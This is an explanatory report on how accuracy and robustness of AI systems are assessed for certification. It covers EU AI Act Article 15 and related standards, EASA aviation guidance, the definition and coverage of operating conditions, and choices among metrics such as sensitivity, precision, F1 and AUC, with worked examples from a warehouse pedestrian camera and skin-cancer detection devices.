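# Accuracy and robustness benchmarks in the certification of AI systems: choosing tests and relating scores to field performance

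## What certification requires on accuracy and robustness

Certification is the process of confirming that a product meets stated requirements before people may sell or use it. For products that contain artificial intelligence (AI), this includes judging whether the developer's test results give good reason to expect the system to work where its buyers will use it. Driver-assistance systems, aircraft equipment, diagnostic devices and cameras on industrial machines all need this judgment, and each sector has its own approval rules. In the European Union (EU), the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, adds common requirements for the AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including requirements on accuracy and robustness.

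EU law calls the procedure conformity assessment. In some cases the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, carries out the assessment alone and signs a declaration. In other cases a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated for the task, carries it out. Only this second route produces a certificate in the strict sense. Here, "assessor" means whoever judges the evidence for approval, whether that is a notified body, an authority, a test laboratory or the provider itself.

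### The basic terms

A hypothetical warehouse truck has a camera that detects pedestrians. The camera's developers train it on one collection of images and compute its score on a separate collection, called the test set. A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a scoring rule, used to measure one system or compare several.

In the law, accuracy broadly means how well a system performs its intended task, while in statistics it means the share of outputs that are correct. If most of the test images showed empty aisles, the invented camera could score very high on statistical accuracy without ever detecting anyone, but no assessor would call it accurate in the legal sense.

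Robustness is how well a system maintains its performance when inputs or conditions change. One common change is distribution shift, a difference between the data developers used to build or test a system and the data it receives in use. For example, the camera's makers might take all their pictures in bright warehouses, and a customer might then drive the truck through a dim cold store.

### Article 15

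Article 15 of the Act, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 15*, requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. It prescribes no minimum percentage, maximum error rate or metric, so a provider cannot look up the score that a pedestrian detector, for example, must reach.

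The appropriate level of accuracy and robustness depends on the system's intended purpose, according to the Act's preamble (Future of Life Institute, *Recital 74*), and on the state of the art. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) defines the state of the art as a stage of technical capability, at a given time, that rests on consolidated findings and that practitioners accept as good practice. A detection rate that is good enough for counting parcels may therefore be far too low for stopping a truck, and a rate that passed in one year could presumably fall short a few years later, once better detectors have become common.

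The Article's second paragraph requires the Commission to "encourage, as appropriate" the development of benchmarks and measurement methodologies, in cooperation with metrology and benchmarking authorities, among others. It does not oblige the Commission to publish a benchmark by any date, or providers to use one.

Providers must state the system's levels of accuracy, and the metrics behind them, in the instructions for use. Article 13 of the Act, on information for users, also requires the instructions to cover robustness, the level that users can expect, and known circumstances that may affect that level. A buyer can therefore compare the system's behaviour in the field with a declared figure. But the provider still decides which metric to use, how to weigh several metrics, what to test on and where to set the threshold, and how informative the figure is depends on those choices.

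Paragraph 1 requires an appropriate level of robustness, while paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" against errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system or its environment, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. Paragraph 4 also covers systems that continue learning after sale, whose biased outputs can feed back into their later inputs. Paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, covers deliberate attacks, including data poisoning, where an attacker corrupts the training data, and adversarial examples, which are inputs crafted to make the model fail.

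Machine-learning researchers generally treat resistance to adversarial examples as a kind of robustness, but the Act treats it as part of cybersecurity. The "robustness" section of a test report may therefore contain evidence for two legal requirements, which an assessor has to separate. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) aim to narrow this gap between the legal terms and machine-learning research in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*.

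*Lost in Vagueness* (2025) raises a more basic difficulty by arguing that robustness is not a fixed property of a system. A claim of robustness is meaningful only when it names the aspect of performance that should stay stable ("robustness of what"), the disturbances the system must withstand ("robustness to what") and the environment in which it operates. For the invented camera, a laboratory could test the claim that it detects the same share of pedestrians when dust covers part of the lens in an unheated loading bay. These conditions come from the operational design domain (ODD), the stated operating conditions for which the makers designed the system.

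### Who assesses, and what the file must contain

High-risk systems fall into two groups, which differ in who assesses them. The first group covers uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring. Providers usually assess these systems themselves through internal control, though some biometric systems must be assessed by a notified body.

The second group is AI in products already covered by the EU safety legislation listed in Annex I. An AI system belongs to this group if it is such a product or a safety component of one, and the sectoral law requires third-party assessment. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the "Digital Omnibus on AI", amended the Act in July 2026 and narrowed what counts as a safety component. Under the official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a component fulfils a safety function if its provider intends it to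 prevent or reduce dangers to people's health and safety, or to property. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or quality control does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The invented camera is a safety component because its purpose is to prevent people from being run over.

For products covered by Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices, the provider follows the sectoral law's assessment procedure, which also covers the AI Act's requirements. Notified bodies that already work under the sectoral law may assess those requirements if the authorities have checked their competence, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

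Some sectoral laws let a manufacturer self-assess, without a notified body, if it has applied harmonised standards, which are European standards with a special legal effect. The amended Article 43 keeps that option only for a manufacturer who has also applied harmonised standards, or common specifications from the Commission, covering all of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Those requirements include accuracy and robustness, and neither has such a standard yet, so on a plain reading the option is unavailable for now. However, the same paragraph provides that high-risk status does not affect the manufacturer's choice of procedure, and that AI alone is no reason to require a third party. These provisions are hard to reconcile, and a manufacturer who plans to self-assess would do well to ask its authority how it interprets them.

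Whoever assesses works largely from the technical documentation, which must demonstrate that the system complies. The minimum contents are in Annex IV. As the European Commission's online copy of the annex sets out, the file must describe:

- the validation and testing procedures, and the main characteristics of the data used in them;
- the metrics for accuracy, for robustness and for compliance with the other requirements;
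- potentially discriminatory impacts;
- the test logs, and all test reports, with dates and the signatures of the people responsible.

The annex, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, also requires the provider to describe the system's capabilities and limitations, including the overall accuracy expected for its intended purpose and the accuracy for specific persons or groups on whom it will be used. A single average is therefore not enough where performance differs between groups. Smaller companies may provide this information on a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept.

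The annex lists the types of evidence required but does not specify how strong the evidence must be. It sets no minimum number of test cases, and even a thin test report would satisfy the list if it were dated and signed. The assessor has to judge whether the report supports the claim.

### Dates, and products under their own law

The Omnibus also postponed Article 15, which now applies from 2 December 2027 to the systems in Annex III (originally August 2026) and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the products of Annex I (originally August 2027). Older guidance still gives the original dates. The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) list late standards among the reasons for the change, along with delays in setting up national authorities and assessment bodies.

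Article 15 may not apply in full to a product with its own sectoral law, even if that law is listed in Section A. Where sectoral law already gives equal or better protection, the Commission can limit how Articles 9 to 15 apply to particular products, and it must adopt the acts specifying these cases by 2 August 2027. A medical device maker will not know before then exactly how much of Article 15 it has to meet.

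Article 15 does not apply directly to products covered by the laws in Section B of Annex I, which include those on civil aviation and the type-approval of road vehicles. Only a handful of the Act's provisions do, and the requirements apply to these products, if at all, through the sector's own rules. One of the provisions that applies directly, the new Article 60a, lets member states allow tests of such products in real-world conditions to check them against the Act's requirements, including Article 15.

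The invented truck is machinery, which the 2024 text of the Act placed in Section A. The Omnibus amends the aviation safety regulation, (EU) 2018/1139, and the Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, so a truck maker has to read the amended Machinery Regulation together with the amended annex. If machinery is in Section A, the camera must meet Article 15 as part of the machinery assessment. If it is in Section B, the corresponding duties have to come from machinery law. The engineering evidence would probably be much the same in either case, but it would have to satisfy a different legal requirement.

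### The draft standards

Harmonised standards should specify much of what the word "appropriate" leaves open. Once such a standard is cited in the EU's Official Journal, anyone who follows it has a presumption of conformity with the legal requirements it covers. The European Commission explains in its Q&A page *Verständnis der Standardisierung des KI-Gesetzes* that this shifts the burden of proof to the authorities, who must then show that the product does not conform.

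The work is more than a year late. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025, and renewed the request in June 2025 with a deadline of 31 August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service last updated in October 2026, records that they missed both. By that update, they had published one of the requested standards, on quality management systems. To speed things up, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that drafts could skip the formal vote after a positive public enquiry. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that comments from the enquiry go into the next version, so a first edition may come out with known objections unresolved.

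Accuracy and robustness fall under the AI trustworthiness framework, prEN 18229, a draft series ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). Its numbering has changed, so part numbers in older documents may be out of date. The series originally had two parts, and Part 2 covered both accuracy and robustness. By July 2026, Part 2 covered transparency instead, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (Portail Qualité, 2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal. In August the committee opened two new projects to cover accuracy and robustness.

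| Part of prEN 18229 | Subject | State |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logging | Public enquiry since 28 May 2026; publication planned for 30 May 2027 |
| 2 | Transparency | Draft available |
| 3 | Human oversight | In development |
| 4 | Accuracy | Project begun 4 August 2026; no draft listed |
| 5 | Robustness | Project begun 4 August 2026; no draft listed |

DIN, the German standards institute, still sells the draft of Part 2 under its old title, "Accuracy and robustness", although the abstract in its *AI trustworthiness framework* describes a document on transparency. The accuracy guide from AESIA, the Spanish AI agency, also refers readers to Part 2. For a provider looking for test requirements, prEN 18229-2 is the wrong document.

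Part 4 is to contain terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for accuracy, and according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* it is not specific to any sector. It is therefore unlikely to set a minimum for a particular task, such as a detection rate for pedestrians. The Commission requested testing methods and "objectively verifiable criteria". A standard can provide these by prescribing how to choose and justify an accuracy level, without setting the level itself. *Lost in Vagueness* similarly criticizes the planned standards on robustness for aiming to cover all sectors and not yet offering the range of technical options that the Commission requested.

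The draft standard prEN 18281, on evaluation methods for computer vision systems, comes closest to covering the invented camera. It has been at public enquiry since March 2026, with publication planned for March 2027. According to the summary in iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence*, it covers quantitative metrics and other evaluation methods, with guidance on choosing them and interpreting the results.

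The schedule for the two new parts is tight. Part 1 is due to be published a year after enquiry. If Part 4 takes as long, its draft must reach enquiry around the end of 2026 to be published by December 2027, and the Commission will need additional time to review it before citing it in the Official Journal. Makers of products under Annex I have eight more months. Some providers will probably have to justify their accuracy levels without a harmonised standard, using the state of the art and their own risk analysis.

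### Aviation and US medical devices

Aviation is outside the direct reach of Article 15 and is developing its own requirements. In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) opened a consultation on NPA 2025-07, a non-binding notice of proposed amendment with detailed specifications and guidance for trustworthy AI. EASA's approach calls for evidence about the whole development process, from the definition of the ODD through the data to the trained model, and test scores are one part of that evidence. The industry bodies EUROCAE and SAE International have worked jointly on a related engineering process standard, ED-324 (ARP6983 at SAE). An applicant can rely on ED-324 only once EUROCAE has issued the final text and EASA has recognised it as a means of compliance, and both are worth confirming before a project commits to it.

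In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most AI medical devices through a route called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. The standard is therefore often another device's performance, whereas the AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy. For a device with no such predecessor, the FDA can set special controls, which may include specified performance tests, and later devices of that type must meet them too. Like the AI Act, the FDA's system sets no general accuracy figure. But FDA staff examine the evidence before the device goes on sale, an outside check that many providers of high-risk systems under Annex III of the AI Act will not face.

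## Describing operating conditions and building tests from them

The AI Act lets the provider choose what to test on, so an assessor has to judge the choice of test conditions as well as the score. Developers start from the intended use, which for the invented truck camera might be to detect pedestrians in the truck's path early enough for the truck to stop. That is too vague to test, so they list the conditions that could affect detection, such as light, weather and distance, and set a range for each. They then divide the ranges into test cells, each a combination of conditions that they test and score separately. For each cell, they collect images and estimate how often its conditions occur in use. These estimates form the operational profile.

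### Listing the conditions

Makers of automated road vehicles have the most practice in writing such lists, and an international standard, ISO 34503, gives them a taxonomy of conditions and a table format. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, adapted both for aircraft at the German Aerospace Center (DLR). The taxonomy has three main groups. Scenery covers whatever stays in place, the environment covers weather and also things like radio links, and dynamic elements are the other road users or aircraft and the system itself. For the invented truck, part of the table could look like this:

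| Group | Condition | Qualifier | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Place | Include | Lit aisles, loading docks, yard |
| Environment | Light at floor level | Include | 5 to 1,000 lux |
| Environment | Rain | Include | Up to 10 mm per hour |
| Environment | Snow | Exclude | Any |
| Dynamic elements | Truck speed | Include | 0 to 10 km/h |
| Dynamic elements | Distance to pedestrian | Include | 2 to 17 m |

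"Include" means the system must work in that condition, in any combination with the other included conditions. "Exclude" means the operator must not use the system in that condition, or must switch it off. If a condition is not in the table, it is assumed to have no effect on the system, and the developers must check that assumption.

Werner and colleagues take the first operating conditions from a concept of operations, a plain description of who will use the system, for what tasks and in which situations, including some outside the system's limits. The developers then add conditions from the technical standards for that kind of product and from people who know the work. A new condition may reveal a situation that nobody had described, so they revise the list of conditions and the concept of operations until the two agree.

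*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposes extending the method to AI systems in general. Khlaaf argues that most assessments of AI models audit general properties without stating operating conditions, which makes the risks of a general-purpose model impossible to evaluate because it has so many possible applications. Khlaaf's remedy is to pick an application, write an ODD for it and look for hazards within it. This works well for a product with one purpose. It is less clear how it would work for a chatbot that accepts any text, because nothing stops users from leaving the ODD with their next question.

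### The whole system and the AI component

In road-vehicle engineering, the operational design domain (ODD) describes the conditions for the whole vehicle. In its concept paper on machine learning (Issue 2, March 2024), EASA calls the conditions for the whole system the operational domain (OD) and uses ODD only for the conditions of the component that contains the machine-learning model. An assessor who reads "ODD" in a file therefore has to find out which meaning the author intends.

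EASA separates the component's ODD from the OD because aircraft makers already describe their products' operating conditions, but too coarsely for anyone to choose training and test data from them. The ODD adds parameters that matter only to the sensor and the model, such as image brightness, contrast, and blur from a vibrating camera. Developers must trace each ODD parameter to its counterpart in the OD, if it has one. A parameter's range can be narrower than in the OD, for example if the model performs too poorly in bad weather, but another part of the system must then handle the excluded conditions. In exceptional cases the range can be wider, because data from beyond the operating limits may improve the model. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) also defines the ODD through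 the data, whereas most road-vehicle ODDs are based on driving scenarios.

The invented truck's OD includes pedestrians up to 17 metres away, but the model receives pixels, so that distance has to be translated into a height in the image. If the camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person 1.70 metres tall at 17 metres is 1,000 × 1.70 / 17 = 100 pixels tall. Someone crouching at half that height is only 50 pixels tall, so the ODD has to include pedestrians as small as 50 pixels. The calculation also shows that posture is a condition missing from the table.

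Werner and colleagues worked through a real case, PYCASX, experimental software that warns pilots of a coming collision. Its OD allows altitudes from 10,000 to 66,000 feet. The component that gives climb and descend advice needs only the difference in altitude between two aircraft, so its ODD replaces altitude with a relative altitude of up to 10,000 feet either way. That is the gap two aircraft can close in 60 seconds if each climbs or descends at 5,000 feet per minute. The ODD also sets the GPS error to zero and, to match earlier research, the pilot's reaction time to zero. Both assumptions are easy to find in the table and convenient for a demonstration, but real pilots take time to react, and a certification authority would presumably ask for a different value.

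### The operational profile and the weighted miss rate

The developers of the hypothetical camera choose three test cells and collect 10,000 images of pedestrians. A miss is an image in which the camera fails to detect the pedestrian.

| Test cell | Images | Misses | Miss rate | Share of test set | Share in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lit aisles | 9,000 | 90 | 1% | 90% | 70% |
| Loading docks | 800 | 24 | 3% | 8% | 20% |
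| Yard at night or in rain | 200 | 24 | 12% | 2% | 10% |

The camera misses 138 of the 10,000 pedestrians, so the overall miss rate is 1.38%. But this figure gives each cell the weight that it happens to have in the test set, and the developers took most of their pictures where taking pictures was easy. To estimate the miss rate in use, they multiply each cell's miss rate by its share in use and add up the results:

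0.70 × 1% + 0.20 × 3% + 0.10 × 12% = 0.7% + 0.6% + 1.2% = 2.5%

The profile-weighted miss rate of 2.5% is thus almost twice the overall rate, for the same camera and images. The yard accounts for 1.2 of those 2.5 percentage points, although only 2% of the test images come from there. If the developers have money for more images, the yard is the obvious place to take them.

The shares must count the same thing as the miss rates, which here is pedestrians. A truck might spend 10% of its working hours in the yard but meet only 2% of its pedestrians there, or the reverse if drivers walk about between parked lorries. Operating hours are much easier to log than encounters, so it is worth asking which a provider has used. A provider can get the right count by recording footage on trucks already in service and counting the people in a random sample of it. A provider with no trucks in service has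 to borrow figures from similar products or estimate them.

Even a correct average can mislead an individual customer. A company that runs its trucks only in the yard, on night shifts, should expect a rate of about 12%. The provider can avoid misleading such customers by publishing the rate for each cell next to the average. Article 13 of the Act seems to require something similar, because it obliges providers to state known circumstances that affect accuracy.

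### Complete and representative data

EASA expects data sets to be both complete and representative. A complete data set covers every part of the ODD. To check this, EASA suggests dividing the space of conditions into hypercubes, with one dimension for each parameter, and counting the data points in each. A representative data set contains conditions in the proportions in which they occur, and its data points are drawn independently of each other.

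For the invented camera, a representative set of 10,000 images would have 7,000 from lit aisles, 2,000 from the docks and 1,000 from the yard. A set designed for completeness might have equal numbers from all three. The actual set fits neither description. A good way to get both benefits from a test set is to collect enough images in every cell, however rare, and then weight each cell's miss rate by its share of the operational profile, as in the calculation above. This works only if every cell has images, because an empty cell has no miss rate to weight.

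When a few numerical parameters, such as altitude or time of day, describe the operating conditions, standard statistical tests can compare their distribution in the data with the expected one. Images are harder to check this way. A developer can measure their brightness, but EASA warns that such parameters may be too shallow and that nobody can list every possible background.

An EASA research project on this problem, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), ran for two years with funding from the EU's Horizon Europe programme. The contractors were Airbus Protect, LNE (the French national testing laboratory) and Numalis, which makes tools for checking AI models. The project also covered robustness and generalisation (performance on data not used in training). It used three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic controllers' speech, finding damage on aircraft in photographs, and avoiding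 collisions between drones and other aircraft.

Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, in *MLEAP Final report* (May 2024), began by identifying more than fifteen factors that influence completeness and representativeness, and reviewed over 80 references for methods of assessing them. They tried the most promising methods on small practice data sets, then on larger ones that they knew well, and finally on the aviation data. EASA's concept paper describes several of the candidates from the project's interim report:

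- Principal component analysis squeezes the data into two or three dimensions, so that an expert can look for gaps and clusters in a plot.
- Entropy-based analysis looks for regions of the data so complex that the set probably has too few examples of them.
- Sample-wise similarity compares two data sets, for instance to see whether the test data resemble the training data.

The methods gave results for tables of numbers and for images, but nothing helpful for the speech data. None could isolate a single group of the factors, partly because few had been designed to measure completeness or representativeness. Galibert and colleagues call the information the methods provide "fuzzy" and say it needs rigorous expert analysis. They dismissed few methods outright and found the results encouraging overall, but concluded that no single method or tool is enough. They recommend starting from the ODD,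 which specifies what data to collect, and then using the trained model's behaviour to find what the data still lack.

The finding is somewhat more credible because the team was looking for methods to recommend. So if a provider submits only a "representativeness score" from a commercial tool, the assessor has good grounds to ask what else supports the claim. In its concept paper, EASA similarly calls for case-by-case assessment with several methods and, in most cases, extensive expert judgement.

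### Work since MLEAP

Later researchers have made the most progress in describing the ODD and checking coverage, with much of the work coming from DLR. Werner and colleagues compared their ODD for horizontal collision avoidance with MLEAP's for the same task. MLEAP's has six attributes, while theirs has 16, including how fast the aircraft can turn and its type. Without the aircraft type, the data could include encounters with helicopters even though the developers had only aeroplanes in mind.

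Their table also has a column for the distribution of each attribute, which EASA requires and MLEAP's ODD lacks. They filled it in only for attributes with a single fixed value, because they said the others depend on data still to come, so the operational profile remains unwritten. Waiting for the data also risks a circular argument, because a distribution that developers take from their own data set describes what they collected. For the invented truck, a column filled in this way would put 90% of pedestrians in lit aisles, the share in the data set.

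Each added attribute multiplies the number of test cells. If the invented truck's operating conditions were divided into three places, four light levels, three levels of rain, four distances and two postures, there would be 288 cells, with about 35 images each. Adding three more conditions with four levels each would raise this to 18,432 cells, which is more cells than images.

Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, propose a procedure for bringing the number down. The developers first merge related parameters, for example the type and intensity of precipitation. Next they work out which parameters depend on each other, either through physics or only statistically, and remove combinations that cannot occur or do not matter for safety. For the truck, rain in an indoor aisle would go. If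 they are unsure about a combination, they keep it. Leaving out combinations merely because they are improbable needs the authority's consent. They then divide each remaining parameter into bins, with finer bins where safety depends on small differences, and calculate the coverage:

coverage = cells with at least one data point / all remaining cells

The result has to be 1. If it is lower, the procedure lists the empty cells, and the developers run tests for those cells and recalculate.

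Stefani and colleagues tried this on VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance system with five variables. Dividing four of them into 100, 32, 32 and 60 bins gives more than six million combinations, about three times the number of records available. Many of these combinations can be ruled out on physical grounds. For instance, when two aircraft are seconds from their closest point, only a small difference in altitude can still lead to a collision, so large differences can be excluded. The procedure removed about 60% of the combinations and, by their account, kept every one relevant to safety.

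This improves on inspecting a plot because an assessor can check a list of empty cells. However, a ratio of 1 is still weak evidence of performance. It requires only one data point per cell, and with a single image a cell's miss rate can only be 0% or 100%. Stefani and colleagues make a related point about software testing, where a test can run a faulty line of code without revealing the fault. They call coverage a prerequisite for correct behaviour but not a guarantee of it. Their procedure also excludes categories that have no natural order. This matters little for VerticalCAS, but for a pedestrian camera it means that types of clothing can't be included.

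Another approach is to derive the ODD from recorded data. Experts can state the range of a single parameter fairly easily, but often cannot say how parameters limit each other, for example how the landing speed of an aircraft depends on weather and visibility. In the method of Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, each recorded condition becomes the centre of a bell-shaped function, or kernel, which is 1 at that point and falls towards 0 with distance. For a new condition x, the kernels give N values α₁(x) to α_N(x), and the method combines them:

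α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

If two nearby records give 0.6 and 0.5 and all others give 0, then α(x) is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The condition counts as part of the ODD if α(x) reaches a threshold. The developers first decide how many valid conditions the threshold may wrongly exclude, then calibrate it on held-back records. If they also have examples of conditions outside the ODD, the method shrinks the nearest kernels until α(x) is well below the threshold for all of these examples.

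The resulting ODD can have irregular boundaries that no table of ranges could describe. But the method merges near-identical records and does not account for how often each condition occurred, so it yields a boundary without an operational profile. It also leaves any condition far from every record outside the ODD, even one that will occur every winter where the product is used. Werner and colleagues recommend using existing data sets to discover attributes, but advise against generating the whole ODD from them because the data may not represent the real environment. They also find it unclear whether EASA would accept an ODD derived from data. The two papers share four authors, so this looks more like an open question within one research group than a dispute between groups. It seems sensible to combine the two approaches by having experts write the table and using recorded data to find its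 errors.

EASA is still revising its guidance. The proposed Issue 3 of its concept paper, published on 3 June 2026 for ten weeks of public comment, extends the guidance to advanced automation and further AI techniques (EASA, 2026). EUROCAE lists the process standard ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. For now, an applicant has to propose a method of showing completeness and defend it.

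### What an ODD leaves out

Unlisted conditions are the hardest gap to deal with, because coverage is calculated only from the parameters someone has thought to list. Suppose that every pedestrian in the invented test set is a warehouse employee in a reflective vest. Visiting lorry drivers in dark coats might be much harder to detect, but clothing is not in the table, so the coverage would still be 1. Expert review helps to find missing parameters, and EASA expects it. Developers can also find them by examining the misses. If an unusual number of the 138 misses show people carrying boxes, that is a new parameter to list. A separate problem is that reweighting cannot establish how the system performs in conditions that the test data lack altogether.

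A single cell can also combine conditions with different miss rates. The third cell of the invented example covers both night and rain. Suppose 150 of its 200 images show dry nights, with 12 misses, and 50 show rain, also with 12 misses. The miss rates are then 8% and 24%, and the cell's 12% average depends on the mix. If half of the pedestrians in that cell appear in rain in use, the cell's rate is 16% and the camera's weighted rate rises from 2.5% to 2.9%. The calculation assumes that the images in each cell resemble what the camera records under those conditions in use, and a developer who uses broad cells has to show that they do.

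Combinations of conditions are hard to describe in the table format, which can give only the full range of each parameter, as Werner and colleagues acknowledge. It cannot express a rule such as "up to 10 km/h indoors but only 6 km/h in the yard". Rare combinations are also hard to collect. If 5% of pedestrians appear in rain and 1% are crouching, and the two are unrelated, a representative set of 10,000 images would contain about five people crouching in the rain. But the two may well be related, because drivers crouch outdoors to put chocks under the wheels of a lorry. Multiplying the two frequencies could therefore give far too low a number. Developers can stage such scenes or generate synthetic images. EASA accepts synthetic data as a complement in the test set, but ideally wants most of the set to come from real recordings.

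The frequencies are usually rough estimates, and they change with the season and the customer. A simple way to check how much this matters is to vary them. If the yard's share in the invented example were 5% instead of 10%, with the difference going to the lit aisles, the weighted miss rate would be 1.95%. At 20% it would be 3.6%. Each percentage point that moves from the aisles to the yard adds 0.11 points. The miss rates also have their own statistical uncertainty, which is largest in the yard, where the 12% comes from only 200 images. If the weighted miss rate had to stay below 3%, the decision would depend on how well the provider knows where its customers drive their trucks.

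## Choosing metrics and acceptance thresholds

A 3% limit on the invented camera's weighted miss rate does not limit false alarms. A camera that stopped the truck every few seconds, whether or not anyone was there, would miss almost nobody and pass. So before an assessor can use a limit, someone has to decide which errors to measure, how to weigh them against each other and how many of each are acceptable.

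Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, divide this work into four choices: selecting metrics, balancing them, measuring them on representative data, and setting the acceptance threshold, the performance a system must reach before it goes into use. They call these choices "techno-normative" because each requires judging which harms are acceptable, even when it looks like a technical detail. Their running example is software that detects melanoma.

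### Metrics from right and wrong answers

When a system answers yes or no, there are four possible outcomes. A true positive (TP) is a correct yes and a true negative (TN) is a correct no. A false positive (FP) is a false alarm, and a false negative (FN) is a miss. The common metrics are ratios calculated from the counts of these outcomes.

| Metric | Formula | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, or recall | TP / (TP + FN) | False alarms |
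| Miss rate | FN / (TP + FN) | False alarms |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | Misses |
| Precision, or positive predictive value | TP / (TP + FP) | Misses |
| Negative predictive value | TN / (TN + FN) | False alarms |
| Accuracy (statistical) | (TP + TN) / all cases | Which kind of error occurred |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | Correct negatives, and which kind of error occurred |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, and developers often report it as a fair summary of both. Suppose two detectors each face 100 pedestrians. One finds 96 and raises 44 false alarms. The other finds 80 and raises 20 false alarms. Both have an F1 of 80%, but the second misses 20 pedestrians, five times as many as the first.

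*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) compared 32 metrics on two criteria. A metric should be "proper", meaning that a model with the correct probabilities gets the best expected score. It should also either measure purely statistical performance or correctly account for how serious each type of error is. F1 was the only metric that met neither criterion.

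### The effect of prevalence

Prevalence is the share of cases that are truly positive. The table below shows results for a system with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity on two sets of 10,000 cases.

| | 50% positive | 1% positive |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 4,500 | 90 |
| False negatives | 500 | 10 |
| False positives | 250 | 495 |
| True negatives | 4,750 | 9,405 |
| Precision | 94.7% | 15.4% |
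| Negative predictive value | 90.5% | 99.9% |
| Accuracy (statistical) | 92.5% | 95.0% |
| F1 | 92.3% | 26.3% |

The system is the same in both columns, but at 1% prevalence more than five out of six alarms are false, because there are so many more negative cases that can trigger one. Statistical accuracy still rises, and a program that always answered no would score even higher, at 99%. If a provider tests on a balanced set and sells the system for a use where positives are rare, the precision in the test report will be far higher than the precision in the field.

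Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues discuss a claim that an app detects melanoma with "99.8% accuracy". They point out that melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program that never reported it could score about as well. This is true of statistical accuracy, but the app's maker, Skin Analytics, makes a narrower claim. *DERM makes medical history as world’s first autonomous skin cancer detection system* gives 99.8% as the rate "in ruling out cancer", against 98.9% for dermatologists. This is presumably the negative predictive value, the share of cleared patients who have no cancer.

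Negative predictive value has a similar weakness. At 1% prevalence, the system in the table has a negative predictive value of 99.9%, although it misses one positive case in ten. *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, by McLauchlan, Jacklin and colleagues, reports values for DERM in use of 99.9% for melanoma and 99.5% for all skin cancers. Without the prevalence, a reader cannot work out from these figures how many cancers the system missed. For DERM+, a different version, Dermsquared's *AAD* (2026) reports a sensitivity of 93.7% for melanoma, or about six missed melanomas in every hundred.

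Statistical accuracy can also make a device look worse than it is. DermaSensor, which makes another device for checking skin lesions, tested it on 1,579 lesions that primary care doctors had biopsied, of which 224 were malignant. Its sensitivity was 95.5% and its specificity 20.7%, so it flagged about 214 of the cancers and cleared about 280 of the 1,355 benign lesions. Medical Device Network reports that only one in six lesions with a positive result was cancerous. The device's statistical accuracy was 31%, while calling every lesion benign would have scored 86% and missed every cancer.

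### Scores, operating thresholds and calibration

Most systems produce a score, and the operating threshold turns it into a yes or no. Lowering the threshold gives fewer misses and more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under the curve (AUC or AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

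The AUC therefore describes how well a system ranks cases, but not how it performs at the threshold used in the product. Experts disagree about using it when positives are rare. ISO/IEC TS 4213, *Assessment of machine learning classification performance* (2022), recommends the precision-recall curve for such data, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that the AUC can be deceptive. Van Calster and colleagues see no grounds for calling it misleading, because it measures ranking and people blame it for not measuring something else. They also object that precision-recall curves ignore true negatives, which matter in medicine because each one is a healthy person spared treatment.

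The operating threshold should depend on the harm each kind of error does. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. If doctors choose more extensive surgery whenever the probability is at least t, they accept up to (1 − t) / t unnecessary operations for each necessary one. At the commonly recommended threshold of 10%, they accept up to nine. For the same model and operation, clinicians from several countries proposed thresholds from 5% to 40%, which correspond to between 19 and 1.5 unnecessary operations.

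Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues are wary of such ratios, because using a single number implies that a patient's death can be weighed against the efficiency of a health service, which some ethicists dispute. But every operating threshold implies some ratio, and stating it lets readers discuss it. Compared with biopsying every lesion in its study, DermaSensor's device would have avoided about 280 benign biopsies and missed ten cancers. Using the device is therefore better than biopsying every lesion only if missing a cancer is less than 28 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

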